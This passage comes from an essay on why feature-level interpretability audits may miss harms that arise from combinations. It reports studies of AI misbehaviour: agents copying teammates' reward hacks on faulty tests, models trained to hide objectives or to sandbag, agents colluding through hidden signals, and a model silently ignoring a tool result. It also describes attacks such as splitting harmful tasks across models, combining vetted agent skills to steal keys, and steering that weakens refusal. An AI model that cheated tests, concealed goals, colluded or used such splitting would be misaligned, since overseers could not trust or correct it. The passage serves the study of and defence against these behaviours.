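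### Steering with several features at once

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They took 16 steering features, each from a different layer of Llama-3.1 8B, from *CorrSteer* (2025), which selects features whose activity during an answer correlates with success at the task. They tried 1,024 combinations and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

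Here the effects did not come close to adding up. The additive formula left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and the pairwise formula left 39 percent. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.59 with the additive formula and 0.78 with the pairwise formula. Results also varied between fields, with the additive formula leaving 22 percent unexplained in engineering but 92 percent in chemistry.

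Some of that 39 percent is fitting error rather than interaction. In five of the 14 fields, the pairwise formula did worse than the additive one on new combinations. The best possible pairwise formula could not do worse than the best additive one, because it could match it by setting its extra terms to zero.

Two differences from the main experiments could explain why the steering effects were much less additive. The steering experiment changed features in 16 layers, so later features acted on activations that earlier ones had already changed, whereas the main experiments altered only one layer at a time. It also measured accuracy, which changes in jumps because the model's answer changes only when one option overtakes another. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but auditors should not assume that the small residuals found in single layers will stay small when changes span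 many layers.

Steering can also make a model less safe when the steered feature has nothing to do with harm. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 1 and 13 percent, and that steering with harmless SAE features has a comparable effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) also finds that steering for benign purposes weakens refusal.

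An auditor might steer with such a feature on ordinary prompts and see no harm. The harm appears only when the user also makes a harmful request, so it depends on the steered feature together with whatever the request activates. The audit would therefore have to include harmful requests, even for features with innocent labels. These results do not show that a user could get the same effect through a prompt, since steering can put a model into states that no prompt produces.

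### A dictionary with interaction terms

Like the red triangle, the name Starbucks can have its own entry in an ordinary SAE's dictionary or be split between two, one for stars and one for coffee. The split version would look the same as a text that merely mentions both. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added products of features to the SAE's sum:

x = b + (sum of fᵢdᵢ over single features) + λ₂ × (sum of fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ over pairs) + λ₃ × (sum of fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ over triples) + e

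The pair term for features i and j has its own direction, dᵢⱼ, and contributes only when both features are active. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall influence of pairs and triples. If both weights are zero, the model is an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead gives each feature a list of numbers, typically 64. To find the direction for a pair, it multiplies the two lists number by number and uses the products to mix 64 shared directions. In GPT-2 Small, the interaction terms made the SAE only about 3 percent larger.

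One of the pairs PolySAE learned combines a feature for "star" with one for "coffee" and is active on "Starbucks". Another combines "genetic" with "mod" in a text about genetically modified trees. In four models with up to about two billion parameters, PolySAE reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Its single features distinguished categories of text better, scoring about 8 points higher on average on a standard measure.

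The strength of an interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the two features occurred together (correlation 0.06), so an auditor who tested only the most common pairs could miss many of the strongest interactions.

Among the 10,000 most active features in GPT-2 Small, about 292,000 of 50 million pairs interacted noticeably. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 pairs on how well the interaction matched the concept one would expect from the two features. About 12 percent scored above 0.9 out of 1. So for most of the rated pairs, an auditor could not rely on the two features' labels to tell what they do together.

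In a steering test, the researchers chose 27 combined concepts and, for each one, added the directions of the two relevant features on prompts where the concept might come up. The target word rose in the model's ranking of next words in 230 of 324 cases and fell in three. This shows that PolySAE's single features are useful for steering, but it does not directly test the pair terms, because the researchers added the two single-feature directions and not dᵢⱼ.

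PolySAE could help an auditor find harmful pairs that an ordinary SAE splits into harmless parts. But its interaction terms describe what one layer contains, whereas Ma and colleagues measured interactions that arise as later layers process the features. Koromilas and colleagues did not test any harmful behaviour. Very rare combinations also have as little influence on PolySAE's training as on an ordinary SAE's.

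### How a small average residual can hide a rare harm

SAR is an average too, so it can be tiny even when one combination is dangerous. Suppose that each of 16 features adds 1 to some output, and that ten of them together add another 1, which is the harmful effect. Writing x for a feature that is either on (1) or off (0):

output = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆ + (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)

To calculate SAR₁, we first need the variance of the output when each feature is on half the time. It has three parts:

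- Each single effect has a variance of 1/4, so the 16 together contribute 4.
- The harmful effect occurs in one subset out of 1,024, so its variance is 1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024, or about 0.00098.
- The harmful effect also varies together with each of its ten features. Each covariance is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048, and each counts twice, which adds 20/2,048, or about 0.00977.

The total is about 4.01074.

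Only the ten features behind the harm can interact. For any group of k of them, the interaction is 1 if the other 10 − k are all on and 0 otherwise, so its average is (1/2)^(10 − k). Squaring this gives (1/4)^(10 − k), and multiplying by the weight (1/4)^k from the theorem gives (1/4)^10, or 1/1,048,576, whatever the size of the group.

The ten features form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. Leaving out the empty group and the ten single features, 1,013 groups remain, so the interactions contribute 1,013/1,048,576, or about 0.00097. Dividing by the variance gives:

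SAR₁ = 0.00097 / 4.01074 ≈ 0.00024

The additive formula therefore explains 99.98 percent of the variation, more than for any of the six tasks in the three main models. Yet when all ten features are on, it predicts a harmful effect of about 0.01 instead of 1. Adding pairs to the formula barely helps. SAR₂ is still about 0.00023, because only 45 of the 1,013 groups are pairs. Even if the harmful effect were ten times a single feature's effect, SAR₁ would be only 0.023, about the same as for verb agreement in Mistral-7B.

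Estimating the residual from a sample makes the problem worse. If an auditor draws 384 subsets at random, there is a 69 percent chance that none contains all ten features. The harmful effect would then be missing from the data, and the estimated residual would be zero.

In this example, the auditor would still see the harm on the original prompt, where all 16 features are active. A harm that needs ten features would be harder to discover if no test prompt activates all ten together. Ma and colleagues' main experiments could not reveal such a harm, because they only removed features that were already active.

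A small average error still allows a very large error on one subset. With 16 features, an SAR₁ of 0.02 allows all the squared error to come from one of the 65,536 subsets. The additive formula could then be wrong about that subset by √(0.02 × 65,536), or about 36 standard deviations of the output. Ma and colleagues prove that a small residual limits how often the best formula puts two subsets in the wrong order, with mistakes counting more when the two outputs differ widely. But this limit is also an average over random subsets, so one very rare subset hardly affects it.

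There is some evidence that smaller groups of features show warning signs of large interactions. Butler and colleagues studied interactions between words in film reviews and between words and image patches in captioned pictures. They listed the largest interactions for each input and checked whether each would stay on the list if any one of its members were removed. On average, this was true more than 80 percent of the time.

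If harmful interactions between features followed the same pattern, testing small groups might reveal that a larger interaction exists. But the pattern was a tendency among the largest interactions in two small models, and smaller groups may give only a faint signal. In the example with ten features, switching on nine of them produces only their ordinary effects. Butler and colleagues also note that their search method works less well when large interactions appear without smaller ones.

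Research on circuits has found a wide gap between average and worst cases in real models. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, each meant to explain how a small language model performs one task. For each task, they ran the circuit on a million combinations of inputs, replacing the activity of the rest of the model with its activity on a different input. They measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the full model's, using a score that is zero when the two agree exactly.

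The circuit that identifies who received an object had an average score of 5.2 and a worst score of 14.6. A circuit that completes descriptions of computer code had an average of 3.9 and a worst score of 12.1. Both worst scores were more than five standard deviations above the average. The third circuit, which deals with numbers, was more reliable, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

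The worst inputs were ordinary sentences. The first circuit often failed on sentences in which one person gives another a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. The test used only eight objects, so the circuit may well do worse on others.

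## Harm assembled from harmless skills, steps and agents

The interactions measured so far take place inside one model, mostly at a single layer and token. But a model also writes long answers, handles many separate requests, uses software that other people wrote and works alongside other models. The parts of a harmful result can be spread across any of these. A feature audit covers the activations of one model, which may contain all of those parts, some of them or none.

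### Abilities that appear when skills join up

A compositional capability is the ability to do a task by combining skills learned separately. A model that can translate French and summarise English may be able to summarise a French article in English without having practised that task. A dangerous ability could likewise consist entirely of ordinary skills.

Suppose that a task needs five skills, that it fails if any of them fails, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance of completing the task is then the chance for one skill multiplied by itself five times:

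| Success rate of each skill | Success rate of the task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

Between the first row and the last, each skill's reliability less than doubles, but the task becomes about 19 times as likely to succeed. A tester who tried the task 20 times at the first stage would have a 53 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

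*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of jump in small image generators. The pictures varied in shape, colour and size, with two options for each, and the training examples left out some of the eight combinations. As training went on, the generators learned to draw the missing combinations, first those that differed from a training example in one property and later those that differed in two. The researchers explain the ability's sudden appearance by multiplication, as in the table.

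Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one for each property, which accounts for some of the suddenness. Multiplying is reasonable, since a small blue triangle has to be small, blue and a triangle. But the numbers in the table rise smoothly, and look like a jump only to someone who tests rarely or ignores low success rates. They also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

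*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues mathematically that as language models scale up, their competence at groups of skills improves almost as fast as their competence at single skills. The argument assumes that each piece of text draws on a random group of skills. It also assumes the scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as models and their training data grow. According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), the result means that a model with ten times as many parameters handles combinations of 2k skills as well as the smaller model handles combinations of k.

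Ten thousand skills form about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training text could cover. A model competent at even a tenth of these groups must therefore have acquired combinations that were not in its training data, so nobody could list them by reading that data. Arora and Goyal add that most abilities improve gradually as models grow, and they consider "slow emergence" the more correct term.

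The table depends on the skills failing independently. Suppose each of the five skills succeeds half the time. The task also succeeds half the time if they all fail on the same attempts, but it may never succeed if they fail on different ones. If each skill succeeds 90 percent of the time, the task can succeed between 50 and 90 percent of the time.

Newer work suggests that skills learned separately often combine poorly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained small language models on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Some models practised only single operations, and others practised whole sequences. Practice on sequences usually helped with both, but practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences. The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to merge several intermediate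 results. All the models were almost perfect at single operations, but as the problems grew longer, the models that had practised only those operations soon scored nearly zero on the whole task.

The researchers also prove that if a model makes errors on a share ε of single-step tests, its chance of failing a task of T steps is at most C × ε. C is at least T, and it is larger if the tests rarely covered situations that arise mid-task. With five steps, a 10 percent error rate and the best possible coverage, the model fails at most half the time, which matches the bottom of the range above. With poor coverage, C × ε exceeds 1 and the limit is useless. Merging tasks can also contain situations that no single-step test includes, so even a perfect score on single steps does not guarantee success on the whole task.

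Tests of single skills may therefore make a dangerous ability look closer than it is. But training models on composed tasks can close the gap quickly. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs improved models' results on chains of three. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), besides having the skills, a model needs to recognise that a task is a composition and match each skill to the right step.

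A compositional capability belongs to a single model, so in principle it could be detected from that model's features. But the features for all five skills might be present, and correctly labelled, long before the model can combine the skills reliably. An auditor who checked each feature separately would not notice when the model became able to do so.

### Agent skills that pass vetting separately

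Developers of AI agents also use "skill" to mean an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that equips an agent for a particular job. Public marketplaces offer thousands of these skills, and security scanners usually check each one separately, but an agent can use several installed skills together.

*Runaway Reaction* represents a skill by the sequences of actions it allows, with each action used at most once. A skill with two possible actions allows four sequences: either action alone, or both in either order. An agent with two such skills that have no action in common has four actions and 64 possible sequences. Eight of these use actions from only one skill, and the other 56 mix actions from both. If all 64 are safe, each skill must be safe, because its own four sequences are among them. But the safety of the eight single-skill sequences does not show whether the other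 56 are safe, and a scanner that checks one skill at a time never examines those. Like Spera's non-compositionality theorem, this result does not establish how often combining safe parts causes harm in practice.

To measure this, the researchers searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that together had the capabilities needed for a given attack. They chose 70 pairs for each of eight attacks, such as stealing passwords or destroying files. In one pair, the first skill reads a project's settings, which may include secret keys, and the second sends whatever it receives to an outside address. Three scanners passed about 98 percent of the individual skills. The researchers then had an agent use each pair in an isolated test environment and counted an attack only if its effects appeared there.

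With prompts that mentioned only a harmless task, the results depended strongly on how the researchers had chosen the pairs:

| How the pairs were chosen | Harm with unmodified skills | Harm after editing both skills |
|---|---|---|
| For complementary capabilities | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| For relevance to the attack | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| At random | 3.1% | 4.5% |

The edits connected the two skills more closely, and each edited skill still had to pass one of the scanners by itself. When the prompt also contained hints that helped the agent connect the skills, unmodified complementary pairs caused harm in 27.9 percent of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model and 9.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini.

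The 17 percent figure applies to someone looking for a harmful pair. The figure for random pairs better indicates what an ordinary user might encounter by accident, though it too comes from a test designed around attacks.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 651 skills from a marketplace that each passed their security policy. They checked all 211,575 possible pairs for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. The check flagged 22 percent of the pairs. It was deliberately oversensitive, so people reviewed a sample of 200 flagged cases, from which the researchers estimate that about 18 percent of the flagged cases were real risks. Since a pair can match several forbidden combinations, they put the share of all pairs that are risky at roughly 4 percent, and at most about 7 percent.

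They also asked agents directly to carry out one kind of attack with a risky pair of skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials and completed the chain of actions in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed (17 of 18 trials). In this experiment, harm depended on whether the model would carry out the request, not on which pair of skills was installed. The finding does not apply directly to *Runaway Reaction*, where the prompts were harmless and the agent had no harmful request to refuse.

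Skills can also affect an agent's judgment. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes three ways that skills combine to cause harm. In capability flow, one skill supplies what another needs, such as a target. In trust transfer, one skill's favourable assessment makes a later risky action look legitimate. In authorization confusion, the agent mistakes a description for permission. For example, it might treat a skill's report that a request "appears documented" as formal approval.

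When an agent reads both skills and decides what to do, a single model processes them together, so an auditor could study the model's features while it uses the pair. But an audit completed before release could not include skills published afterwards, which is a problem for the coverage premise. Some of the harm may also never reach the model's activations. If a script does something that the model neither reads about beforehand nor is told about afterwards, an auditor can find it only by inspecting the script.

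### Tasks split between requests or models

A person can divide a harmful project into parts that look innocent and give them to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that complies. In one test, the task was to write programs with deliberate security flaws. Claude 3 Opus alone never produced a program that both worked and contained the flaw, Llama 2 70B alone did so in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and the two together did so in 43 percent.

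The gain was smaller when the weaker model could already do more alone. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25 percent to 31 percent with help from Claude 3 Opus. Another AI model graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain a rise from 3 to 43 percent. No jailbreak was involved, and the stronger model did only harmless work.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, extended this research to agents that act through databases, file stores and messaging systems. They wrote 253 harmful tasks and gave them to seven agents, first whole and then as a series of separate steps. Three safety classifiers, judging each step on its own, labelled about 97 percent of the steps harmless. Six of the agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 percent of the split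 ones. These six completed at most 2.8 percent of the tasks when whole and 43 to 68 percent when split. Failures on split tasks were usually due to mistakes rather than refusals.

The researchers cleared the conversation between steps, as if each request came from a different account. This makes the problem much harder for an auditor than a jailbreak within one conversation. A model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it receives, so if a step in a harmful project matches an honest user's request word for word, and the rest of the text matches too, the activations are the same. Even a complete, correctly labeled list of features then can't distinguish the two cases.

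In practice, an agent could find traces of the larger project in files and databases that the agents had changed in earlier steps. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the weaker model did receive a harmful request, so its features might have shown that the request was harmful. But people can run such models on their own computers, where no developer is monitoring the activations.

This kind of misuse could still happen even if all four premises of the argument for certification were true of the stronger model, because that model never produced the harmful output itself. Its certificate would be correct but would not cover what other people and models did with its harmless answers.

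A company can respond by examining requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor can block a task split across requests if it correctly groups all of the task's requests. But an attacker may get through by using several accounts that the company cannot connect, and grouping unrelated requests by mistake can make innocent users look dangerous. Better knowledge of the model's features would not solve these problems, because the missing information is about who sent the requests.

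### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lead one another into bad behaviour when nobody is trying to misuse them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the main experiments, which used GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent of agents that worked alone cheated.

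Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

The comparison between 7 and 94 percent overstates the influence of teammates, because agents in teams were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44 percent of agents cheated when the record contained none and 96 percent when it contained one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9 to 86 percent. A teammate's example therefore has a large effect of its own, though not on every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record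 contained an accepted cheat.

Vaid found evidence that agents may copy an accepted cheat both because acceptance acts as permission and because the cheat shows them a method that works. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent, so approval matters. But most agents still copied, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had examined the code and almost always rejected the cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which nobody's work was marked as accepted: 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

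The models' weights never changed, and the tendency to cheat depended on what an agent had read. Agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 percent.

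An auditor who studied GPT-5.6 Luna only when it was programming alone would have seen little cheating and might have judged its features harmless. However, each agent that cheated wrote the whole cheat itself, with the teammate's example in its own context. Unlike the harm from a split task, this harm occurs within one model, and an auditor whose tests included shared records could have found it.

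### When a model represents what the pieces add up to

A defender of feature audits can reply that a model may represent the purpose or context of a task even when every visible step looks harmless. An auditor could then look for that representation instead of judging the steps one by one.

Vaid found some evidence that Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, represents a teammate's cheat partly as permission to cheat. Vaid trained a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission, agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain, but both scores are clearly above zero.

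That would help an auditor who already suspected permission was the problem. A feature for permission is harmless by itself and should be active whenever a user allows something. It leads to harm here only when combined with a rule against cheating, a faulty test and a record that contradicts the rule.

Context can also build up over a conversation. *NeuroFilter* (2026) points out that a probe applied to single messages can miss a conversation that gradually moves towards something forbidden through messages that each look innocent. Its monitor therefore also measures how the model's activations, computed from the entire conversation so far, change with each new message. This can work only if the relevant messages are in the same conversation.

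An auditor could look for harm that several agents produce together by combining readings from all of them. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to each agent and pooled the scores to detect secret cooperation. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on games of blackjack in which some agents passed hidden signals. On each of four open models, the best pooling method ranked a game with collusion above an honest game at least 99 percent of the time. Monitors that read only the agents' messages could not tell the two kinds of game apart without examples of such signalling.

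The researchers had instructed these agents to collude. The probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion arose without instructions, so spontaneous collusion may look different inside a model. No single way of pooling was best on every task, and a company that had to choose one in advance might do worse than 99 percent. The approach also requires access to every agent's activations, which no single company has when the agents run on different companies' models.

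Even within one model, the signal of harmful intent may be weak or misleading. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes that an attacker could dilute it with harmless text, and that a long technical discussion between experts can produce activations similar to those of malicious planning. If harmful instructions are scattered over several documents, there may be nothing to detect until the model combines them.

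Harm may also arise without any harmful purpose. In trust transfer, a reviewing tool can give an honest but mistaken assessment, and an agent relying on it can act because it believes somebody has approved the action. A perfect reading of that agent's features would show it following what it took to be its instructions. To find the mistake, an auditor would have to check whether anybody had actually approved the action.

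## What feature audits have found and which claims they support

Researchers test audits by training a model to have a hidden flaw and giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. These tests measure how often auditors find a flaw that exists. A safety certificate, however, relies on auditors finding no flaw and concluding that none exists.

### A model that exploited its grader

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do this. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which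 listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases ranged from innocuous, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful, such as an aversion to recommending that users visit a doctor. The model was then trained to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that audited the model discovered its hidden objective. Auditors can therefore find a flaw that a model has learned to hide. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data.

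The same is true of SAEs. When another group replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents succeeded if their SAE was trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on the model's data may work mainly as a complicated way of searching that data. A developer auditing its own model has the data, so it can still use such an SAE. However, the SAE might miss a concept that is rare in the data or one that the model pieced together from many documents.

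Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, even when the auditor could also search the model's training data. Its features revealed single biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward model bias that connected them. An auditor judging features one at a time would have no reason to object to a preference for chocolate. The concern was why the model had this preference along with dozens of others.

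### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model is too few to compare auditing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model, at one of two strengths, not to confess when questioned.

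The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens of its own, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools had the target write the user's next message (53.2 percent) or continue a reply the auditor had begun (51.6 percent).

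SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran each target on 50 general prompts, listed the strongest features at each token, and discarded tokens whose features did not seem to share a theme. This sometimes turned up what the auditor needed. For example, the agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary conversation and in eight with the SAE tool, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. With the helper-written text tool, the agent identified the bias in 15 runs.

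The SAE also produced a relevant clue that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated at impossible programming problems, it found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. The feature's label was accurate, but it described an ordinary subject, and the harm came from the model cheating when a problem had no honest solution.

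Another of the behaviours resembles a logical AND. The model gives researchers from Anthropic, and no one else, only positive feedback. A feature for Anthropic and a feature for praise would each look harmless, and a general prompt need not activate both together. None of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped find this behaviour. When the helper-driven tool made the model write messages as a user, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

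These results may understate what an SAE can contribute. The simpler versions of the three best tools did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. A more capable auditor, or one that chose its own prompts for the SAE, might get more from the features. But if a tool works only for a better auditor, the audit's result depends on the auditor as well as on the model.

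Success also depended heavily on how a model had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

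### A test with innocent models in it

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that do not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model because they believe it is weak.

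A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give any model odd habits to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. To win, they had to assign at least 90 percent confidence to sandbagging in each model that did it and no more than 50 percent in each model that didn't, and explain their evidence clearly.

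The blue team classified one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, mainly because their odd habits looked suspicious in transcripts. Probes on the models' activations correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model. But the red team's distractions also triggered the probes on models that were not sandbagging, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust the probes.

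In a further 80 hours, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question was enough to make the sandbagging models perform at full strength. This exposed the sandbagging model the team had missed, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team's final score was two out of five. Developers may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without knowing which models had it.

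Nobody used SAEs during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards, when they already knew the answers, and list them among the methods that showed promise. But they did not find strong evidence that any of these methods would have let the blue team win. Knowing which model is at fault lets an analyst pick out the relevant feature from thousands, but an auditor has to choose without that knowledge.

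### Reading activations as sentences

Researchers have learned a great deal from SAEs and similar tools, but the features these tools find need interpretation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the tools "don't speak for themselves" and describes a method that replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the originals. Each description covers everything that seems important in an activation at once, and can mention several things and how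 they relate, so this is not a feature audit in the strict sense.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian text. This led the auditors to look for faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found them.

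In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this account by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Neither feature is suspicious on its own. The auditors could explain the misreporting only by looking at how the two features competed, and they did so on a transcript that testing had already flagged as strange.

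The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about a passage against its text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model believes. They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods.

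Agents using this tool on the model with the hidden objective found the root cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Some descriptions named the invented Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text did not contain it. The two networks had started as copies of the audited model, so they had presumably inherited its knowledge. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the model revealed the connection to reward models. Those from one trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never that connection, so an auditor who read only the later layer would have missed the explanation for the biases.

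### Detecting rare attacks on a fixed budget

Auditors can also use features to monitor a model while it is in use. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compares monitors by the decisions they lead to. In one task, a model reads programs, some of which contain a working backdoor (a hidden flaw that an attacker can use). A monitor gives each program a suspicion score based on the model's activations, and a reviewer inspects only the highest-scoring 2 percent.

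When 1 percent of the programs had backdoors, a monitor using all 3,584 numbers in an activation of Qwen2.5-7B let through 2.05 backdoors on average. A monitor using 127 SAE features let through 4.67, and asking the model how suspicious each program looked let through 11.85. The features therefore carried useful information, but less than the full activation.

Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the main results and does not draw a general conclusion about SAEs from it. The SAE also had about 115 features active at a time, compared with the 240 reported in its published description, so it may not have been working as intended. In two planned comparisons, however, SAE monitors also did worse than monitors that used full activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the SAE monitor let through 9.07 backdoors, compared with 2.18 and 4.95 for two full-activation monitors, and did no better than a monitor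 that used only the text of the problem and the program. In Qwen3.5-9B, the SAE monitor let through 12.73 and the full-activation monitor 6.60, but that SAE was trained on an earlier version of the model.

The gap could mean that the SAE failed to capture some of the evidence of a backdoor in the activation, or that some of it was spread over features the monitor did not use. Either would concern an auditor who reads only a list of features. But the full-activation monitor produces only a score, which doesn't identify what is suspicious about the program.

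Another of Erramilli's tasks tests whether a monitor still works on unfamiliar inputs. An assistant receives requests such as deleting a file, some of them from users who lack permission for that file. A detector trained on activations perfectly separated permitted from forbidden requests within each of four groups of prompts. But its scores ran higher in some groups than in others, so a single cutoff worked badly. With that cutoff, the detector caught 29.2 percent of forbidden requests in the group that combined an unfamiliar operation with an unfamiliar prompt format, while a score computed from the model's own output caught 69.8 percent.

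An accurate account of how components interact doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In GPT-2, a formula with terms for interacting groups of attention heads predicted the average effect of ablating sets of heads better than an additive formula, cutting the error from 0.486 to 0.395. Using it did not reliably lead to better choices of ablations, because the effects varied between prompts. An ablation that always lowers a score by one has the same average effect as an ablation that lowers it by two on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest, but only the first meets the needs of someone who requires a reduction of one on every prompt.

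### From planted flaws to unknown ones

The coverage premise is that findings on tested inputs also hold on untested ones. Tests with planted flaws support it only if those flaws resemble the ones auditors will face in practice. There are reasons to think planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than real ones.

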